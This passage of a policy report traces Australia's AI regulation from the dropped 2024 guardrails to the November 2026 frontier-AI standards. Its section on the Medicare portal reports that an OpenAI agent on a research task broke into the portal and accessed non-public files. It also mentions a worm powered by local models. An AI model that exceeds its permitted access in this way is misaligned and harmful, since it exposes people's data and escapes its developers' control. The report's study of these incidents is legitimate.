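- pass "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" on high-risk uses of AI, the last of the department's three legal options
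- define high-risk uses by principles, and add a list of named uses that would leave room for others
- put general-purpose models, such as large language models, on that list

The second recommendation was a compromise that combined principles with a list. The department had preferred principles alone because lists go out of date, but principles leave businesses unsure whether their uses of AI qualify. With both, a recruitment firm could look up CV screening on the list, and a new use not on the list could still qualify under the principles.

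The third recommendation fits awkwardly with the other two, because a general-purpose model is not a use. Listing one as a high-risk use would have subjected it to the guardrails however people used it, an outcome that Meta and the other large technology companies had opposed.

Senators McGrath and Reynolds of the Coalition, then the main opposition, disagreed with all three in their *Dissenting report*. They wanted an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They also thought that a robust set of principles would make a list unnecessary. That is probably true of CV screening, which the principles would have covered anyway, but it is less convincing for general-purpose models. The department's principles applied to intended or foreseeable uses, and it had proposed a separate route for these models because their later uses are so hard to foresee.

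The two senators did not oppose all regulation. They called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace" and noted that ten months earlier it had admitted existing laws did not adequately prevent harm. They also joined the committee in criticising Meta's answers about its training data.

### How the government dropped the guardrails

Labor won the May 2025 election, and Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister. In August the Productivity Commission published the interim report of the inquiry Meta had made a submission to in June. The commission recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails until the government had finished reviewing existing laws for gaps, and treating AI-specific regulation as a last resort.

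In October 2025 the National AI Centre, the government body that helps businesses adopt AI, released guidance that condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six practices.

The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan's three goals were to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The plan contained neither an AI Act nor the mandatory guardrails. In its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the government instead promised to "update and introduce targeted laws where needed".

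This left most AI subject to existing laws. A job applicant rejected by biased software could still complain under discrimination law, but the software's developer would have no new duty to test it for bias before selling it.

The plan's main new safety body was the Australian AI Safety Institute. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, described its work as evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. The government gave the institute $29.8 million over four years and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute would test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators, but the government stated that it "will not be a regulator", so others would have to act on any dangerous model it found.

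The Australian Government tabled its reply to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the committee's report. It answered the first three recommendations together with several others, and did not accept or reject them individually. It said that established laws, including privacy, consumer, workplace, online safety and anti-discrimination law, would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

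The reply also described narrower measures. In August 2024 the government had amended the criminal law to make clear that the offences of sharing sexual images without consent cover AI-generated images. It had also promised a "digital duty of care", which would require technology companies to prevent a range of online harms.

This approach left the gap that the department had pointed out in 2024. Many existing laws do not bind developers and take effect only after harm has occurred. A digital duty of care would help with online harms, but not with software that wrongly rejects job applicants or misreads medical records. But the government said it was considering where new frontier capabilities would require more action.

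### Did lobbying change the decision?

The decision gave the large technology companies much of what they had asked for, and SOMO has documented how often they met Australian policymakers. At least one industry argument also appears in a parliamentary document. DIGI told the Senate inquiry that existing rules already covered many uses of AI and that the government should consider strengthening them first. McGrath and Reynolds cited DIGI when they argued that an AI Act should be a last resort.

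But they were in opposition and did not make the decision. They also cited the Governance Institute of Australia and the Financial Services Council, so technology companies were not the only ones making the argument. The government's later approach resembled DIGI's advice, but this does not show that DIGI was the reason for it.

The Productivity Commission's advice is a more direct explanation. It was public, specifically addressed the guardrails, and came less than four months before the plan. The Commission's reasoning also suited a government that wanted AI to raise productivity. Lobbying may still have played a part, since Meta and other companies had made submissions to the Commission's inquiry, but the Commission may have reached the same view without them.

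Events overseas probably mattered too. The department had drawn on Canada's AI bill and a US executive order. In January 2025, the bill lapsed when the Canadian prime minister suspended parliament, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Australia could still have followed the European Union, but the argument that it needed to keep up with its allies had weakened.

The effect of the change of minister is harder to assess. Husic had championed the guardrails and Ayres had not, but Ayres could have kept the proposal if the rest of the government had wanted it.

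The government's decision on copyright helps show how much influence the companies had. The Productivity Commission had asked whether Australia should let AI developers copy works for training without permission, which would have saved developers a great deal of money. The government ruled this out in October 2025, a few weeks before it dropped the guardrails.

Lobbying may well have contributed to the decision by keeping the companies' objections in front of ministers for more than a year, but the public evidence does not show that the government would have kept the guardrails without it. There is even less reason to credit Meta in particular, because many other companies shared its objections.

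### The July 2026 plan for national standards

The government began to change course about three months after its reply to the Senate. By 10 July 2026, Charlton had indicated that it was considering new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement, according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a summary by independent MP Kate Chaney on her website. He distinguished between everyday harms from the spread of AI and frontier risks, which could create entirely new kinds of harm.

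Later that month, in *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. Albanese presented the plan in a speech at the University of Sydney. It would set new rules on data centres' energy use and require AI companies to compensate Australian creators. According to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, and the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027.

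The headline measures in these standards concerned energy and copyright, which the ten guardrails had left out or left to other laws, so the standards did not revive the guardrails. But the government was again planning to legislate specifically for AI, which it had avoided doing in December.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as searching the web or running programs. This one was using an unreleased OpenAI model, and OpenAI had given it an internet research task, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference*. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reported that the agent accessed "public and non-public files".

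OpenAI disclosed the breach only in September, after the government had announced its national standards, so the breach cannot explain the government's change of course in July. The breach probably explains why the government then turned its attention to AI companies' own safety practices. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that official emails and text messages revealed delays in Canberra as well.

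The original guardrails would probably not have required OpenAI to report the incident. Under the eighth guardrail, deployers would have had to report incidents to developers, but developers had no duty to tell the government. The conformity assessment would not have helped much either, because it applied before deployment, and OpenAI was still using this model internally.

On 24 September the prime minister's department published the terms of reference for a rapid review, which it would carry out with the national cyber security coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, which runs Medicare payments. They would examine when AI companies should have to report incidents, and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter them. The government had made existing law the basis of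 its whole approach less than ten months earlier.

Parliament had also set up a joint committee in August to look into AI. On 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also recommended that companies wanting to train models in Australia give security agencies early access to the models.

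Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and said the company had added monitoring that let staff stop a training run if a model used the internet in ways it should not. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour (when a model acts against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents involving agents. The review also recommended that the government consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences usually make a company liable for not stopping wrongdoing, even if its managers never intended it.

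The government did not release the findings behind the recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post citing the Guardian. Without them, it is difficult to judge whether the proposed changes fit what went wrong. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that accepting the recommendations created no new duty for companies. The government had agreed to consider a reporting rule, but the review set no start date for one.

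### The announcement of 10 November 2026

On the same day, Albanese went further than the review and announced that the government would legislate mandatory safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that there would be six duties, and that the government defined frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models.

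According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to:

- let independent evaluators test their models
- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents

A new regulator would enforce the standards and could impose "significant penalties". It is unclear how large these would be, or how the regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute, which already tests frontier models.

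The six duties will not be binding until Parliament passes a law, and the timetable for that is also uncertain. In July the government expected to introduce its AI legislation in early 2027, but EconoTimes reported in November that the government had set no date for the bill on frontier companies.

Beyond the pressure from the Medicare breach, The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) linked the plan to wider unease after several hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

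Two weeks later the joint committee published its final report. It made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee supported training frontier models in Australia, but with conditions on the companies that do it. The committee also wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use.

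### How the 2024 and 2026 plans differ

| | Mandatory guardrails, September 2024 | Frontier standards, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| What triggers a duty | A high-risk use, or being a general-purpose model | Developing the most advanced models; the exact threshold is unclear |
| Outside checks | Conformity assessment, possibly by the developer itself | Independent evaluation |
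| Incident reports | From deployers to developers | From companies to the government |
| Open-weight models | Covered, with the details left to consultation | Unclear |
| Enforcement | Existing regulators or a new one, depending on the legal option | A new regulator with significant penalties |
| Status | Dropped in December 2025 | Announced, but not law |

The 2026 plan would cover far fewer organisations than the proposed guardrails, but would require more of those it covers. It would place no duties on a shop with a customer service chatbot or a hospital that uses AI to draft discharge notes. This addresses DIGI's objection that the guardrails would cover low-risk applications.

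The November plan also leaves out many high-risk uses of AI. In Charlton's terms, it deals with frontier risks but does little about everyday harms. Under the guardrails, a firm selling software that screens CVs would have had to test it and keep records, but the firm is unlikely to count as a frontier company under the plan. Job applicants treated unfairly as a result would still have to rely on existing law.

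The plan also conflicts in part with Meta's 2024 position. Meta had argued that rules should focus on how people use AI rather than on the technology itself, but under the frontier standards a company's duties would depend on how advanced its models are, regardless of how its customers use them.

The government has not publicly resolved how to regulate open-weight models. Independent evaluators could test one before its release like any other model, but security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", as Xinhua described them, are difficult to apply to a model that anyone can download. Requiring companies to keep their weights secure permanently would in effect ban open-weight frontier models, while a duty that ended at release would not stop people from later removing a model's safety features.

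Reporting incidents is difficult for a similar reason, because a developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to new regulation in New York State, called for independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. One of its examples is an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to the next. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. If criminals released something like this, frontier companies might have no way to notice it, and under the Australian plan nobody else would have a duty to report it.

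A threshold based on the most advanced models could miss this danger. Frontier models keep improving, so an open-weight model that counts as frontier today may soon fall below the threshold, even though people can still use and modify it.

### Meta since 2024

It is unclear how Meta has responded to the November plan. It might welcome a law that leaves ordinary uses of Llama alone, but in 2024 it warned the NTIA that governments should not require particular tests. Its view of independent evaluation may therefore depend on who chooses the tests.

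It is also uncertain whether Meta would still defend open weights for its best models. It released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025. Three months later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a system for agents, according to Matias and Zhang. It is unclear whether anyone can download the weights of the models behind it. If Meta now keeps its most advanced models closed, it could comply with the Australian standards much as OpenAI could, and its objection about losing control of released weights would apply mainly to its older models.

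Meta had accepted some outside scrutiny in the United States before Australia proposed the guardrails. In July 2023, Meta and six other companies made commitments to the White House, which included having independent experts do part of the testing of their models before release.

That makes it harder for Meta to object in principle to outsiders testing its models. The Australian plan would still go further than the voluntary 2023 commitments, because a regulator could penalise Meta for refusing an evaluation.
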